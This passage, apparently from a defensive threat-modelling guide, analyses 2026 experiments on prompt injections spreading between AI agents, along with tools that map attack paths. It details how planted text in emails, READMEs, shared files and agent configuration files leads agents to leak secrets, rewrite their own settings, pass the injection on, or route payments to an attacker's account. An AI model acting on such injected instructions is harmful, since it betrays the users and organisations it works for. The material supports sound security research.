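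The number of attempts is often just as uncertain. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that there is little historical data on failed attacks, so one of its estimates for a criminal group works backwards from the roughly 12 ransom payments the group is assumed to need each year. If 10% of attacks succeed technically and 30% of those lead to payment, the group must make 400 attacks a year. If only 5% succeeded technically, the estimate would be 800. An analyst who used the 400 attacks to calculate how many would lead to payment would only get back the 12 payments assumed at the start.

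Tests on the company's own agents are better evidence, but a result with no successful attacks can mislead. An attack that works 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing every time in 100 independent tests. A company that saw no successes in 100 tests could therefore still face the 0.78 risk from fifty emails.

Low, moderate and high ratings are the better choice when the values are mostly guesses and the aim is to decide what to fix first. Van hamme and colleagues deliberately keep their scale coarse and record a rating for every node, so that another analyst can check and dispute each judgement. They also suggest improving the ratings with results from security tests or operational logs.

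Probabilities are worth the extra work when comparing designs that get the same rating on a coarse scale, such as one reader and two. These comparisons can be reliable even if the absolute figures are not. For example, halving the chance that Coordinator obeys an instruction also halves the probability for a single email, whatever the other three values are. The analyst should try the highest and lowest plausible values for each leaf, and for the correlation between agents, to see whether the same design is always better. If it is, the company can choose that design without knowing the exact probability of an attack.

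## What experiments measured about injections passing between agents

To put a probability on a join, an analyst needs to know how often the next agent acts on an injected instruction passed on by the previous agent. In the invoice system, this could be the chance that Coordinator requests a payment after receiving a summary with the attacker's account number. Several experiments from 2026 measured something similar, but they differed in how they defined success, how many attempts the attacker had and how the injected text was delivered. Similar percentages from two experiments can therefore describe quite different events.

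### Success rates and the number of attempts

For *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy built a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator assigns tasks to five specialists, which retrieve filings, run code, analyse data, check compliance and write the output. The researchers tested 14 kinds of attack, with 50 different texts for each. An attack succeeded if the target agent acted outside its permitted scope, for example by leaking data or skipping a compliance check. All the agents had instructions to reject unauthorised requests.

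| Where the attack takes place | Kinds of attack | Range of success rates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | 3 | 16–22% | 19% |
| Tool outputs | 4 | 38–48% | 43% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 26–36% | 31% |
| Orchestrator's coordination of the other agents | 3 | 24–32% | 28% |

These are high estimates for the models tested. Paul and Nandy rewrote texts that failed in early rounds until the texts got past the agents' instructions. They also ran each attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported only the highest rate. Picking the highest result inflates the figure even if the models are equally vulnerable. If all three had a true rate of 30% and each were tested 50 times, the highest measured rate would average about 35%.

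The closest match to a join is response poisoning, in which a compromised agent's message manipulates the agent that receives it. It succeeded in 36% of 50 attempts, a sample small enough that the true rate could plausibly be from 24% to 50%. The researchers prepared the attack texts themselves, and a hijacked agent might write something less persuasive.

Smaller tests leave far more uncertainty. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) studied the Agent2Agent protocol with a small group of agents. A root agent running on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model delegated requests to specialists, one of which held a secret. They ran each prompt five times. A request to reveal the secret failed all five times, but a true success rate of up to about 50% could produce that result. When they repeated the request up to 15 times within a run, it succeeded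 in three of five runs.

Another prompt, which included a false reassurance that a protected file was safe, got the file out of the system in all five runs, compared with two of five for the same request without the reassurance. If the reassurance had no effect, a difference this large would still occur by chance about one time in six. The user typed these injections directly, so the test did not measure how often text planted in an email would succeed.

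Qiao and colleagues used a larger sample to test which agent a model chooses to delegate to. They gave GPT-4o and a Gemini model 106 flight-booking requests and a list of agents with descriptions. The models chose the agent with the more positive description about 98% of the time. If Coordinator looks for outside agents, an attacker might therefore get a task by describing their agent favourably.

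Retries also raise the reported rates. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran 2,250 trials on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant from the earlier MATRA example. The trials covered five models, three ways of delivering the text and three harmful actions, with 50 trials of each combination. A trial succeeded only if the victim agent wrote the attacker's text into its own configuration file, carried out the harmful action after a restart and later passed the text on. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5.

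The attacking agent had up to three attempts per trial, each with up to eight conversational turns. The average success rate on the first attempt was about 46%. Further attempts helped less than they would have if each attempt were independent. With GLM-5, the first attempt succeeded fully in 48% of trials, so the text must have reached the configuration file at least that often. Three independent attempts would have put it there in at least 86% of trials, but it got there in only 64%. An attack that fails once is evidently more likely than average to fail again.

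### Why a signature does not stop a hijacked agent

Paul and Nandy also tested four defences. The table shows the success rate of each group of attacks with one defence at a time and with all four:

| Defence | User's input | Tool outputs | Between agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters at every agent's boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
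| Tool permissions limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring of message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The figure for signed messages needs the most caution. Like authentication, a valid signature would not stop the invoice attack, because the summary does come from Reader.

Paul and Nandy argue that signatures prevent response poisoning because an injected instruction cannot forge one. But in their definition, the poisoned message comes from a compromised agent, which can sign it without forgery. Their signed messages also carry a record of the task and the agents that contributed. This record could help if the receiver refused to act on content from certain sources, but the only rule they describe is to quarantine unsigned messages.

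The reported improvement is also larger than their explanation can account for. They say signing prevents three of the four attacks between agents. The fourth floods the receiver with text until its original instructions no longer fit in what the model can read. It succeeded 28% of the time without the defences. If signing stopped the other three completely and had no effect on this one, the average would be 7%, not the reported 2.8%.

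The filters are too weak. Every message between agents passes through them, and they include a length limit intended to stop the flooding attack, but attacks between agents still succeed 31% of the time.

Paul and Nandy report that 4.2% of attacks still succeed with all four defences in place, but weighting the rates in the bottom row by the number of attacks in each group gives 3.2%. They attribute the remaining successes to direct injections and tool outputs, although the same row also shows successes in the other two groups. The 4.2% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the risk that remains in a well-defended system.

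The results for limited permissions are easier to reconcile. Paul and Nandy report that these limits stopped every attempt to use a forbidden tool, but attacks between agents succeeded as often as before. Both can be true because a hijacked agent can still misuse its permitted tools. The drop from 43% to 9.5% when tool outputs were filtered is plausible for attacks that do not adapt. The researchers used a fixed set of texts and did not rewrite them to beat the filters, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

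### How far an injection travels

In a chain of agents, each infected agent has to infect the next. Zhang and colleagues ran 90 chains of up to five hops, 30 for each way of delivering the text:

| How the text reaches the next agent | Success rate per hop | Average chain length |
|---|---|---|
| The agent shares a link to a web page | 86% | 4.1 hops |
| The agent recommends an add-on that contains the text | 96% | 4.8 hops |
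| The agent writes the text in a message | 74% | 3.0 hops |

Links and add-ons deliver an exact copy of the instructions every time. When agents write the message themselves, the instructions become vaguer and less authoritative with each hop. The average success rate of 0.74 per hop suggests that 22% of chains would complete all five hops (0.74^5). If the text keeps getting weaker, however, later hops will succeed less often than the average and fewer chains will get that far.

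The invoice attack also depends on messages that agents write themselves. An account number may be more likely to be passed on intact than a long set of instructions, because it is short and the agents have a good reason to copy it exactly. The 74% rate was apparently measured on Minimax-M2.5, the study's default model, which is particularly compliant.

Injections can also spread between assistants that never exchange messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated 36 workplaces and social groups, each with 3 to 12 people who had their own assistants. Each assistant had a private memory, and information passed between assistants only in files that their users shared. The researchers planted the attacker's text in one file and ran each simulation twice per model. An assistant counted as infected if its memory contained the attacker's goal, which ranged from a harmless false preference to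 running the attacker's software.

| Model | Reached 1 assistant | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 57% | 40% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78% | 67% | 61% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 92% | 88% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 93% | 93% | 76% |

Many chains stopped only because the simulation ended. After correcting for this, the estimated probability that a chain continued for another hop was 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.84 for Kimi-K2.6, 0.93 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Goals that would damage security spread less well, and the share of runs reaching four hops fell to 8% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 39% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

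In these tests, the assistants sent their new files to an outside service run by the attacker, which restored any missing parts of the text. A company that blocks such connections should expect less spread. The researchers tested blocked connections on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with a stricter definition of infection that also required the memory to contain the instructions for spreading. The text infected at least one assistant in 38% of runs, reached a second hop in 30% and a third in 12%.

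Roughly four in five runs that infected one assistant went on to infect another. As a result, the share of runs that reached a second hop was twice the 14% expected if every hop had the same independent probability of 0.38. A workflow that suits the attack at the first hop probably suits it at the next one too.

An instruction can also keep spreading after its original content has changed. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) passed ideas along chains of up to ten hops, clearing each agent's conversation between meetings but keeping its files. In some chains, the infection rate held roughly steady while the original idea faded. In one case, a message promoting American dominance turned into one about the importance of the agents' computer systems.

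The invoice attack fails if the account number changes, no matter how many agents pass on the request. An analyst assessing this join would therefore need to count the messages that keep the exact number. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, texts kept their content much better when they told agents to copy them word for word.

### Whether the sender or the receiver breaks the chain

A single rate per hop combines two events. The infected agent passes the instruction on, and the next agent accepts it. In the invoice trees, these are "Reader copies the instruction into its summary" and "Coordinator treats the instruction as a task". They need different defences, so it helps to know how often each one happens.

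Papadopoulos and colleagues measured this with texts that asked agents to perform an action, such as deleting files or advertising a cryptocurrency. They infected the first agent deliberately by putting the text in its personality file, which the software adds to the model's system prompt in every session. Later agents could save the text there or in an ordinary file. The results depended heavily on where the sender had stored it:

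| Sender | Sender fails to pass it on | Receiver does not accept it | Next agent infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, infected deliberately | 1% | 38% | 61% |
| Later agent, text in its personality file | 23% | 22% | 55% |
| Later agent, text in another file | 68% | 14% | 17% |

When the text was in a later agent's personality file, the agent passed it on 77% of the time, and the receiver accepted it in 55 of those 77 cases (71%). When the text was in another file, the sender passed it on about a third of the time, and the receiver accepted it in about 55% of those cases. Most of the difference therefore comes from senders overlooking or ignoring the text in an ordinary file.

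*Share-Borne AI Virus* reports a similar result for shared files. Once an assistant read a file containing the attacker's goal, it adopted the goal 69% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna, 76% with Kimi-K2.6, 94% with GPT-OSS-120B and 100% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The goal failed to spread more often at the next step, when infected assistants wrote new files. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro included it in 83–86% of those files, and the other two models did so about half as often. In the tests without the attacker's service, assistants that failed to pass on the text mostly left it out rather than garbling it.

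A chain is more likely to continue for another hop than one file is to spread the goal to one reader. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a new file contains the goal about 42% of the time and a reader adopts it 69% of the time, so one file with one reader spreads the goal with a probability of about 0.29. The chain continues for another hop with a probability of 0.71, because an infected assistant can write several files and each file can have several readers. An analyst who used 0.71 for one message from Reader to Coordinator would therefore overestimate the chance that the message spreads the goal.

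The definition of infection also matters here. Papadopoulos and colleagues also infected a team of six coding agents with an ideology of AI supremacy. The agents often recorded the ideology in their memory files, but they ran a network command in only 1 of 20 trials. A high infection rate can therefore accompany a low rate of the harm an analyst wants to model.

### What slows the spread

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning about ideas that try to spread themselves almost completely stopped infection. The warning still worked when the researchers tried to develop new texts to overcome it. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the infecting text.

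Warnings worked less well in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. General advice to be careful reduced the attack success rate from 65% to 55% across four models. The most specific instructions, which told agents never to change their own configuration because of an outside message, reduced it to 37%. The difference between the studies may come from the attacks, since Zhang and colleagues allowed repeated attempts and also delivered text through add-ons, which agents tended to trust. An analyst should therefore test a warning in the system concerned before lowering a leaf's probability because of it.

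Blocking an injection's harmful action may do little to stop the injection from spreading. When Zhang and colleagues restricted which commands the agents could run, the agents carried out none of the harmful actions. But they still saved the attacker's text in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, compared with 79% and 76% without the restriction. These agents resemble Reader, which cannot make a payment but can still send the attacker's request to another agent.

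Running all the tools in a sandbox stopped the whole attack, because the agents could no longer make lasting changes to their configuration files. None of the 50 public configurations that Zhang and colleagues classed as backups or active deployments had this setting enabled. The sandbox would not stop the invoice attack, because that attack doesn't require changing any agent's configuration.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that agents with coding tasks spread the text less, mainly because they got distracted and forgot to pass it on. Agents trusted messages less when they believed the messages came from a social network. In a simulated social network with other posts, the researchers' usual method failed to produce a text that spread well. These findings offer little reassurance about the invoice system, where the agents' task is to pass on suppliers' requests and the messages come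 from colleagues.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* also tested a classifier that checks what an assistant is about to store in memory. The original version detected all 104 infected memories in the main test, but it also flagged all 24 legitimate instructions in a separate test. Changing the classifier to check whether an instruction came from someone other than the user reduced this to 4. The original version detected only one of five false beliefs that came without instructions. An attacker's account number in a supplier file is an entry of this kind because it looks like an ordinary fact.

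### Older results and newer models

Paul and Nandy's models date from 2024, and the model in the small Agent2Agent test is of similar age, so their exact rates should not be used for systems built on current models. Newer models differ greatly from one another, so later studies do not support a simple correction such as halving every old figure.

In the chain experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread any of the texts, even when the researchers had put them in its personality file. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. GPT-5.4 had resisted the ideology of AI supremacy in the coding team, so a model's resistance to one kind of content may not extend to another.

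Attacks on more resistant models can also take longer to develop. *Share-Borne AI Virus* used an AI agent to improve the attack text separately for each model. This took 109 test runs and less than $2 of calls to the model for GPT-OSS-120B, and 4,002 runs and about $199 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers stopped work on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, when the text was reaching a second hop in about 20% of runs.

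A rate measured early in such a search would have made GPT-5.6 Luna look much safer than it turned out to be. The search also takes less effort per victim than it seems, because the finished text worked in workflows and with goals that the researchers had not used to develop it. They did not test the strongest available assistants, so their results do not establish how vulnerable those are.

They also cite a September 2026 report by OpenAI that injections able to copy themselves into emails, files and Slack messages emerged during adversarial training of its models. OpenAI observed no effects outside simulated tool calls. The report is evidence that the problem also affects newer models, but it does not provide a rate.

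Another possible source is a system card, where a developer reports a model's safety tests. If a test has one agent read planted text, its injection rate would apply to Reader opening an email. The rate would apply to Coordinator reading Reader's summary only if the test also included messages from a trusted agent. An analyst would also need to check how many attempts the test allowed the attacker.

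Better resistance to injection may not make the invoice attack less likely, because Reader and Coordinator can cause the payment just by doing their jobs. A more capable agent might even copy the account number more reliably. None of the rates above measures how often agents cause such a payment by doing their jobs, because all these experiments test whether agents can be made to adopt a goal or do something that the user did not ask for.

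### Which values fit a join

A value is suitable for a join if the experiment started from the same event as the upstream tree delivers and counted the same event as the downstream tree requires. These come closest:

| Measured rate | What had already happened | Where it could be used |
|---|---|---|
| 77% pass the text on (Papadopoulos and colleagues) | The sender had the text in its personality file | A sender with a lasting injected instruction |
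| 71% accept the text (the same study) | That sender had passed it on | A receiver that can change its own instructions |
| 69–100% adopt the goal, depending on the model (*Share-Borne AI Virus*) | The assistant had read a file containing it | A receiver that reads shared files and saves memories |
| 74% per hop (Zhang and colleagues) | The sender was infected and wrote the message itself | Sender and receiver combined, with a compliant model |
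| 36% act outside their scope (*Beyond Single-Model Injection*) | The sender was compromised | A receiver using a 2024 model, as a rough estimate |

The 74% already includes the sender's behaviour, so an analyst should not multiply it by another probability that the sender passes the text on. The overall rate of 63% in *AgentWorm* is not suitable for a join between agents because it covers a whole infection cycle with retries. The overall rate of 43% for tool outputs in Paul and Nandy's test is also unsuitable because it measures what an agent does after reading a tool's output.

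Multiplying Paul and Nandy's 43% for tool outputs by their 31% for messages between agents, which gives 13%, does not reliably estimate the share of planted texts that get through both steps. An agent can act outside its scope without sending a harmful message, so some of the 43% would never reach the second step. The 31% also averages four different attacks, whose texts were not the messages produced by the successful attacks on tool outputs.

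Multiplying the rates for each step can give the wrong overall rate, even within a single study. With Kimi-K2.5, Zhang and colleagues found that the victim saved the text in 65% of trials, carried out the harmful action in 48% and passed the text on in 55%. The product of these rates is 17%, but all three events occurred together in 40% of trials. The later rates already include the trials in which the victim never saved the text, so multiplying them by 65% counts those failures again. The correct rate to use after the first step is the share of saved-text trials in which the victim carried out the harmful action, which is 48 out of 65, or about 74%.

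Combining averages from different studies adds further errors. Multiplying the sender's 77% from *Mind Viruses* by the receiver's 69% from *Share-Borne AI Virus* gives 53%, but the two rates come from different setups. The senders in *Mind Viruses* carried texts designed to make agents copy them, while the receivers in *Share-Borne AI Virus* read files that an attacker's service had repaired. The 53% would therefore describe an untested attack on a system that nobody had built.

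A company could test its own invoice system by running the agents in sequence on fraudulent invoices and counting how many of Reader's summaries lead to a payment request with the attacker's exact account number. Until it has those results, it could try values from about 0.3 to 1 for Coordinator's leaf, since most measured rates for receivers fall in that range. For Reader, a value close to 1 is the safer assumption, because copying a supplier's bank details is part of its job.

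## Automating the work with generated trees and code analysis

Whenever a developer adds a tool or changes a message format, an analyst has to redo some of the work described so far. Software can do part of it. The available methods differ in what they read and in what their results establish:

| Method | What it reads | What a result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes the threat model | A code repository or a diagram | The threat is worth considering |
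| Code analysis | Source code | The code seems to allow this path |
| Generation from a formal model | A precise description of the system | The attack is possible in the system as described |

### Language models that write threat models

Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026), in *THREATFOREST*, describe a system that turns a code repository into attack trees. The main steps are:

1. An agent scans the repository and describes the project, including its services, login methods and data flows.
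2. A human expert corrects the description.
3. Another agent interviews the expert to fill gaps in the description.
4. A third agent writes a list of threats, each with an attacker, an action and its consequences.
5. The expert reviews the list for false alarms, wrong priorities and missing threats.
6. For each threat, a separate process builds a tree, matches its steps to known attack techniques and suggests defences.
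7. Ordinary software estimates probabilities and writes the report.

The expert takes part in steps 2, 3 and 5, all before the first tree exists. Ordinary software checks the trees, but only for structural errors, such as a step with no valid parent. Leo and colleagues acknowledge that these checks cannot catch a tree that is well formed but wrong, so someone has to review the trees after the run.

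They tested ThreatForest on seven sample cloud applications, including a chatbot and a travel booking service. Three language-model raters scored the results from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means acceptable and 0.75 means good, and a fourth model could only confirm or lower the scores. For matches to known techniques, the score is the share that the panel considered defensible. For comparison, a single agent running on the same model wrote a whole threat model in one output:

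| | ThreatForest | Single output |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Matches to known techniques | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Defences | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Attack steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Cost per application | $7.78 | $1.33 |

ThreatForest therefore produces far more material of roughly similar quality, except for its matches between steps and entries in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. A small model converts each step and each entry into a list of numbers, and the system picks the entry whose list is closest to the step's. All but one of the 1,585 steps had an entry above the similarity threshold, so a step with no real counterpart nearly always gets a wrong label instead of none.

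Leo and colleagues conclude that the weak point is this matching method, not the use of many agents. The comparison supports this conclusion less clearly than they suggest. They describe both scores as covering the same attack steps, but the single agent wrote its own, much smaller set of trees and may have chosen steps that were easier to match.

In step 7, the software also uses the similarity scores to adjust its probability estimate for each attack step. The similarity between two descriptions is poor evidence of how often an agent will obey an injected instruction, so an analyst should not copy these probabilities onto the leaves of a tree.

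None of the scores measures what share of the real threats ThreatForest found, because there was no independent list of threats to compare with. The raters judged completeness, but a language model may miss the same threats as the model that wrote the list. A judge from a different model family mostly agreed with the panel, so the scores are less likely to reflect the quirks of one family, but both families could still miss the same threats.

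ThreatForest builds its trees in parallel and does not join them, and no tree can draw on another while the system is running. In Leo and colleagues' example, a stolen cloud role lets an attacker steal data and gain further privileges, and the system models the theft of the role twice. An analyst who calculated costs from these trees could make the same mistake as with the forged badge.

The final report lists techniques that appear in several trees, and Leo and colleagues suggest that a future version could compare attack paths across all the threats, which would help to find shared leaves. To trace the invoice attack, the system would also have to recognise that Reader's top threat is a leaf of Coordinator's tree. An analyst should also check that every threat has a tree. The system is designed to produce one tree per threat, but the chatbot had 12 threats and only 9 trees.

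*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) starts from a diagram of the system's architecture. It extends STRIDE's six threat categories with a seventh for attacks specific to AI agents. Several models that can read images each list threats to the components in the diagram, and another model merges the lists.

Bandara and colleagues provide little evidence for their claim that ASTRIDE is accurate. They trained the image-reading models on about 1,200 automatically generated examples and set aside a sixth of these for testing, but they do not report what share of the threats in the test diagrams the models found, or how many of the reported threats were genuine. They offer only training curves and a few examples. In one example, a model listed only prompt injection before training and added corrupted context and unsafe tool calls afterwards, but the longer list is not necessarily more accurate.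 The training curves also show signs of overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and may do worse on new ones.

ASTRIDE also depends on the diagram it receives. If the diagram has no arrow for the payment tool's reply, the models cannot infer that the reply is a second way in for the attacker's text.

### Extracting a graph from the code

Static analysis examines a program without running it. Most static analysis follows function calls and variables, so it can miss connections between agents. For example, a developer may let Coordinator delegate to Payer by adding Payer to a list in Coordinator's settings, without writing any code that calls Payer. The agent framework makes the connection when the program runs.

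Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTFLOW*, built a tool that recognises 143 such constructs in five frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI. It draws a graph whose nodes are agents, prompts, models, tools and other capabilities, memory, and control policies such as human approval. The graph has three types of edge:

- Component edges connect each agent to its prompt, model, tools and memory.
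- Control-flow edges show which tools an agent can call, which agents it can hand work to, and which policies stand in between.
- Data-flow edges show where information can travel, such as through messages, tool results and shared memory.

A language model decides during each run which of these connections to use, so AgentFlow includes every connection that the code seems to allow. In the invented invoice system, the data-flow edges would include this path:

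```
mail tool → Reader → Coordinator → Payer → payment tool
```

To find a risk, AgentFlow searches for a prompt, an agent and a sensitive tool that meet three conditions: information from the prompt can reach the agent, possibly through other agents; the program's control flow allows the agent to reach the tool; and the agent can supply the tool's arguments.

This search starts from prompts, so it would not trace the attacker's email, which enters as a tool's result. If the payment tool were on the list of sensitive tools, AgentFlow would report that Payer's prompt can influence a payment, which is true but not very informative. An analyst could get a more useful finding by writing a search that starts from the mail tool, since the graph already contains the necessary edges.

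Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 real agent programs, and it reported risks in 238 of them. Two of the researchers then read the source code behind 100 of the reports and confirmed 73. In 25 of the other 27, the path was real but the tool was less dangerous than its label suggested. In 13 of those 25, the tool only read local files. The graph's edges were therefore more reliable than the 73% confirmation rate suggests.

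The researchers also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but that AgentFlow had not reported, and found 9 missed risks. This 9% is the share of unreported agents that had a risk, not the share of all risks that AgentFlow missed. For example, if AgentFlow made 1,000 reports and left 9,000 such agents unreported (invented totals), the measured rates would give 730 correct reports and 810 unreported agents with a risk, so it would have found fewer than half. Some of the misses came from tools that the program attached while it was running, and others from custom code that did not follow the framework's usual patterns.

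*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) presents AgentSecGraph, a tool that finds each sensitive operation in the code, such as running a command or deleting a file, and traces its inputs backwards. It draws a small graph for each operation, whose nodes include the source of the input, any trust boundary it crosses, any check that might restrict the operation, and the effect on the outside world. Many of the edges have names such as "may depend on" and "may guard", because the analysis does not prove that an attacker controls the input or that the check works.

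Cui gives the example of three tools that all run a command. The first runs whatever the agent supplies, the second replaces the agent's input with a fixed value, and the third checks the input against a list of permitted commands. A search that looked only for dangerous operations would treat all three the same.

Across 67 repositories, AgentSecGraph found 23,866 sensitive operations. It traced an input to 41% of them and found a possible check for 13%. For calls to external tools, which matter most for agents that delegate work, the figures were 11% and 1.4%. AgentSecGraph recovered no information about permissions, so an analyst could not use these graphs to identify the branches that fixed permissions rule out.

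Cui also reports that the graphs preserved 91.1% of the known security context in nine test cases. This figure is not a detection rate, which Cui says the independent checking was too incomplete to calculate. In a separate test, Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours, of which one was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and 20 had protections or limits on their use. Most paths that such a tool draws may therefore be harmless, at least in code whose developers have added checks.

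AgentSecGraph mostly traces inputs within a small area of code. In the invoice system, it could show that the payment tool accepts any account number Payer supplies, but it probably wouldn't trace that number back to the email. It is better suited to examining the leaf "Payer carries out the request" than to finding joins.

### Turning paths into tests

Neither graph can establish whether an attack would succeed, because that also depends on what the models do and whether the defences work. In *AGENTLENS*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the paths in a graph to design tests of the running system. Their tool, AgentLens, graphs the agent's components and labels the graph with existing defences and possible weaknesses. The weaknesses come from public vulnerability databases and from a language model that scans the code.

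AgentLens then follows the graph from each place where outside content can enter to each dangerous operation. For each path, a language model writes a test attack and places it in a realistic conversation of up to five turns. AgentLens runs the conversation on a working copy of the agent and checks whether it caused a security violation that the researchers defined in advance. Security experts review the findings.

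AgentLens tested 70 paths across five widely used coding agents and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, taking about 40 minutes per agent. In another test, it found 15 of 20 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw with no false alarms. Used alone, AgentLens's underlying language model found at most two of them in each of three attempts, so the graph and the tests helped.

One of the confirmed vulnerabilities, in the coding assistant Aider, closely resembles a join. In Aider, one model plans changes and a second edits the files. Instructions planted in a project's README file could pass from the planning model to the editing model and change the code it wrote. Aider did not check the plan before passing it on. In the invoice system's terms, the planning model's top threat supplied what the editing model's leaf required.

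A confirmed path shows that an attack is possible but not how often it succeeds, so an analyst still has to run the attack many times to estimate the probability for its leaf. A path that fails its test should stay in the tree, because Lv and colleagues chose the five-turn limit to save money, and a longer conversation might succeed.

Two of AgentLens's rules could cause it to miss the invoice attack. First, when time is short, it gives longer paths a lower priority, and the invoice attack has to pass through three agents. Second, it looks for paths with known weaknesses, but the invoice attack can succeed even when every component works as intended. An analyst would have to add the missing weakness by hand, for instance by noting that Coordinator accepts new bank details from summaries. The definition of a violation would also have to include a payment to an unapproved account, since the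 payment call itself is permitted.

### Generating trees from a formal model

*Automated generation of attack trees with optimal shape and labelling* (Gadyatskaya, Mauw and colleagues, 2023) starts from a formal specification, which defines precisely what the system's parts can do. Established methods search the specification for attacks. The paper's algorithm then arranges these attacks into a tree, using the series-parallel graphs from the section on ordering to track which steps must come before others.

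Different trees can describe the same attacks, and Gadyatskaya and colleagues look for a small one. They treat the attacks as an algebraic expression and take out common factors, much as ab + ac becomes a(b + c). Suppose the attacker can put the instruction in the body of an email (b) or in a PDF (d), and the later steps are Reader's summary (r), Coordinator's request (t) and Payer's payment (p). The two attacks combine like this:

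```
OR(SAND(b, r, t, p), SAND(d, r, t, p))     11 nodes
SAND(OR(b, d), r, t, p)                     7 nodes
```

The smaller tree also makes it easier to see that blocking r, t or p would stop both attacks.

The algorithm also labels the nodes. Gadyatskaya and colleagues define a goal's meaning as the set of attacks that achieve it, and look for the label that fits the attacks under each node most tightly. If every attack under a node gets the attacker's account number into a request, this rule favours the more specific wording from the section on joins, "Coordinator sends a payment request naming the attacker's account".

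The method guarantees soundness, meaning every attack in the tree is an attack in the specification. The guarantee does not cover differences between the specification and the real system. If the specification lets only finance staff edit the supplier register, but a developer has since given Coordinator the same permission, the tree will omit the attack through Coordinator and still be sound. A sound tree may also omit attacks that are in the specification, depending on how thorough the search was.

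Someone also has to specify what the language models can do. The simplest choice is to assume, as in the first section, that each model can pass on any text it receives and make any call its permissions allow. This cautious assumption makes the specification much easier to write, but it also includes some attacks that would rarely work.

### What the tools would find in the invoice system

The invoice system is invented, so the table below is a prediction based on how the tools work:

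| Case | Language model | Code analysis | Formal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's faithful summary carries the attacker's account number | May suggest the threat, but might call it "prompt injection" and stop there | Finds the route if the search starts from the mail tool | Finds it if the specification lets summaries carry account numbers |
| Reader and Payer share a supplier file | May find it if the code or diagram shows the file clearly | Finds it if the file is a memory feature that the tool recognises | Finds it if someone included the file |
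| Payer gains a new tool while running | Probably misses it | Probably misses it | Misses it unless the specification allows new tools |
| Verifier belongs to another company | Can suggest general risks | Finds at most the connection to Verifier | Depends on what the analyst assumed about Verifier |

Code analysis has a clear advantage in the first two cases because it can follow connections that a person might forget to draw. But it would not establish whether the messages can carry an account number. If the company limited Reader's output to an amount and a date, AgentFlow might still draw the same edge from Reader to Coordinator, and the analyst would have to notice that the join now fails because the output can't include an account number.

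Testing is of limited help with tools that an agent gains while running. AgentLens chooses its tests from a graph of the code, so a tool missing from the graph probably gets no test. The platform's log of the tools each agent actually had would be a better source, and the analyst could compare it with the graph. For Verifier, the company can test only the replies it receives.

### Injecting the modelling tool

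A language model that reads a repository to write a threat model is itself vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. An attacker might hide text in a README file, a code comment or a software package that the company copied into its project. The text could lead the model to leave out a threat or report a defence that does not exist.

The best evidence for this comes from the vulnerabilities that Lv and colleagues found in coding agents. Besides the case in Aider, they confirmed that malicious instructions in README files and code comments could influence Roo-Code, another coding agent. These results do not measure how often such an attack would succeed against a threat modelling tool. But both kinds of tool read the same files with similar models, so it would be unwise to assume that a threat modelling tool is safer.

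In ThreatForest, the project description from step 1 would be an attractive target because every later step relies on it. If planted text caused the scanning agent to report that a clerk approves every payment, the later agents might leave out the theft or give it a low priority. If the description omitted the payment tool, the software that estimates probabilities could lower the probability of any attack step that mentioned the tool. The model raters in the evaluation also worked from this description, so a similar panel might miss the problem too.

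The attack looks like this as a tree:

```
The threat model omits a real attack  [AND]
├─ The attacker's text reaches the repository
├─ The scanning agent puts a false statement in its description
└─ The expert does not correct the description or notice the missing threat
```

The expert's review in step 2 is therefore an important defence, but only if the expert checks the description against a source other than the model. A list of agents and tools from a program like AgentFlow would work well, because AgentFlow applies fixed rules to the code and instructions in comments do not affect it. An attacker who can change the code could still hide a connection by creating it only when the program runs.

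The company should also run the modelling tool without network access, passwords or permission to change files. ThreatForest already limits its scanning agent to files in the repository. These limits prevent a tool compromised by prompt injection from stealing data or altering the code, but it could still write a false threat model because it must be able to produce one. AgentLens needs further precautions because it runs real attacks. The working copy of the invoice system should use a test bank account and a mailbox that cannot send messages outside the test.

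### Dividing the work

Given these strengths and weaknesses, a company could divide the work like this:

| Task | What the tools do | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the data flows | Code analysis lists agents, tools and connections | Adds tools from the platform's logs, other companies' agents and shared services |
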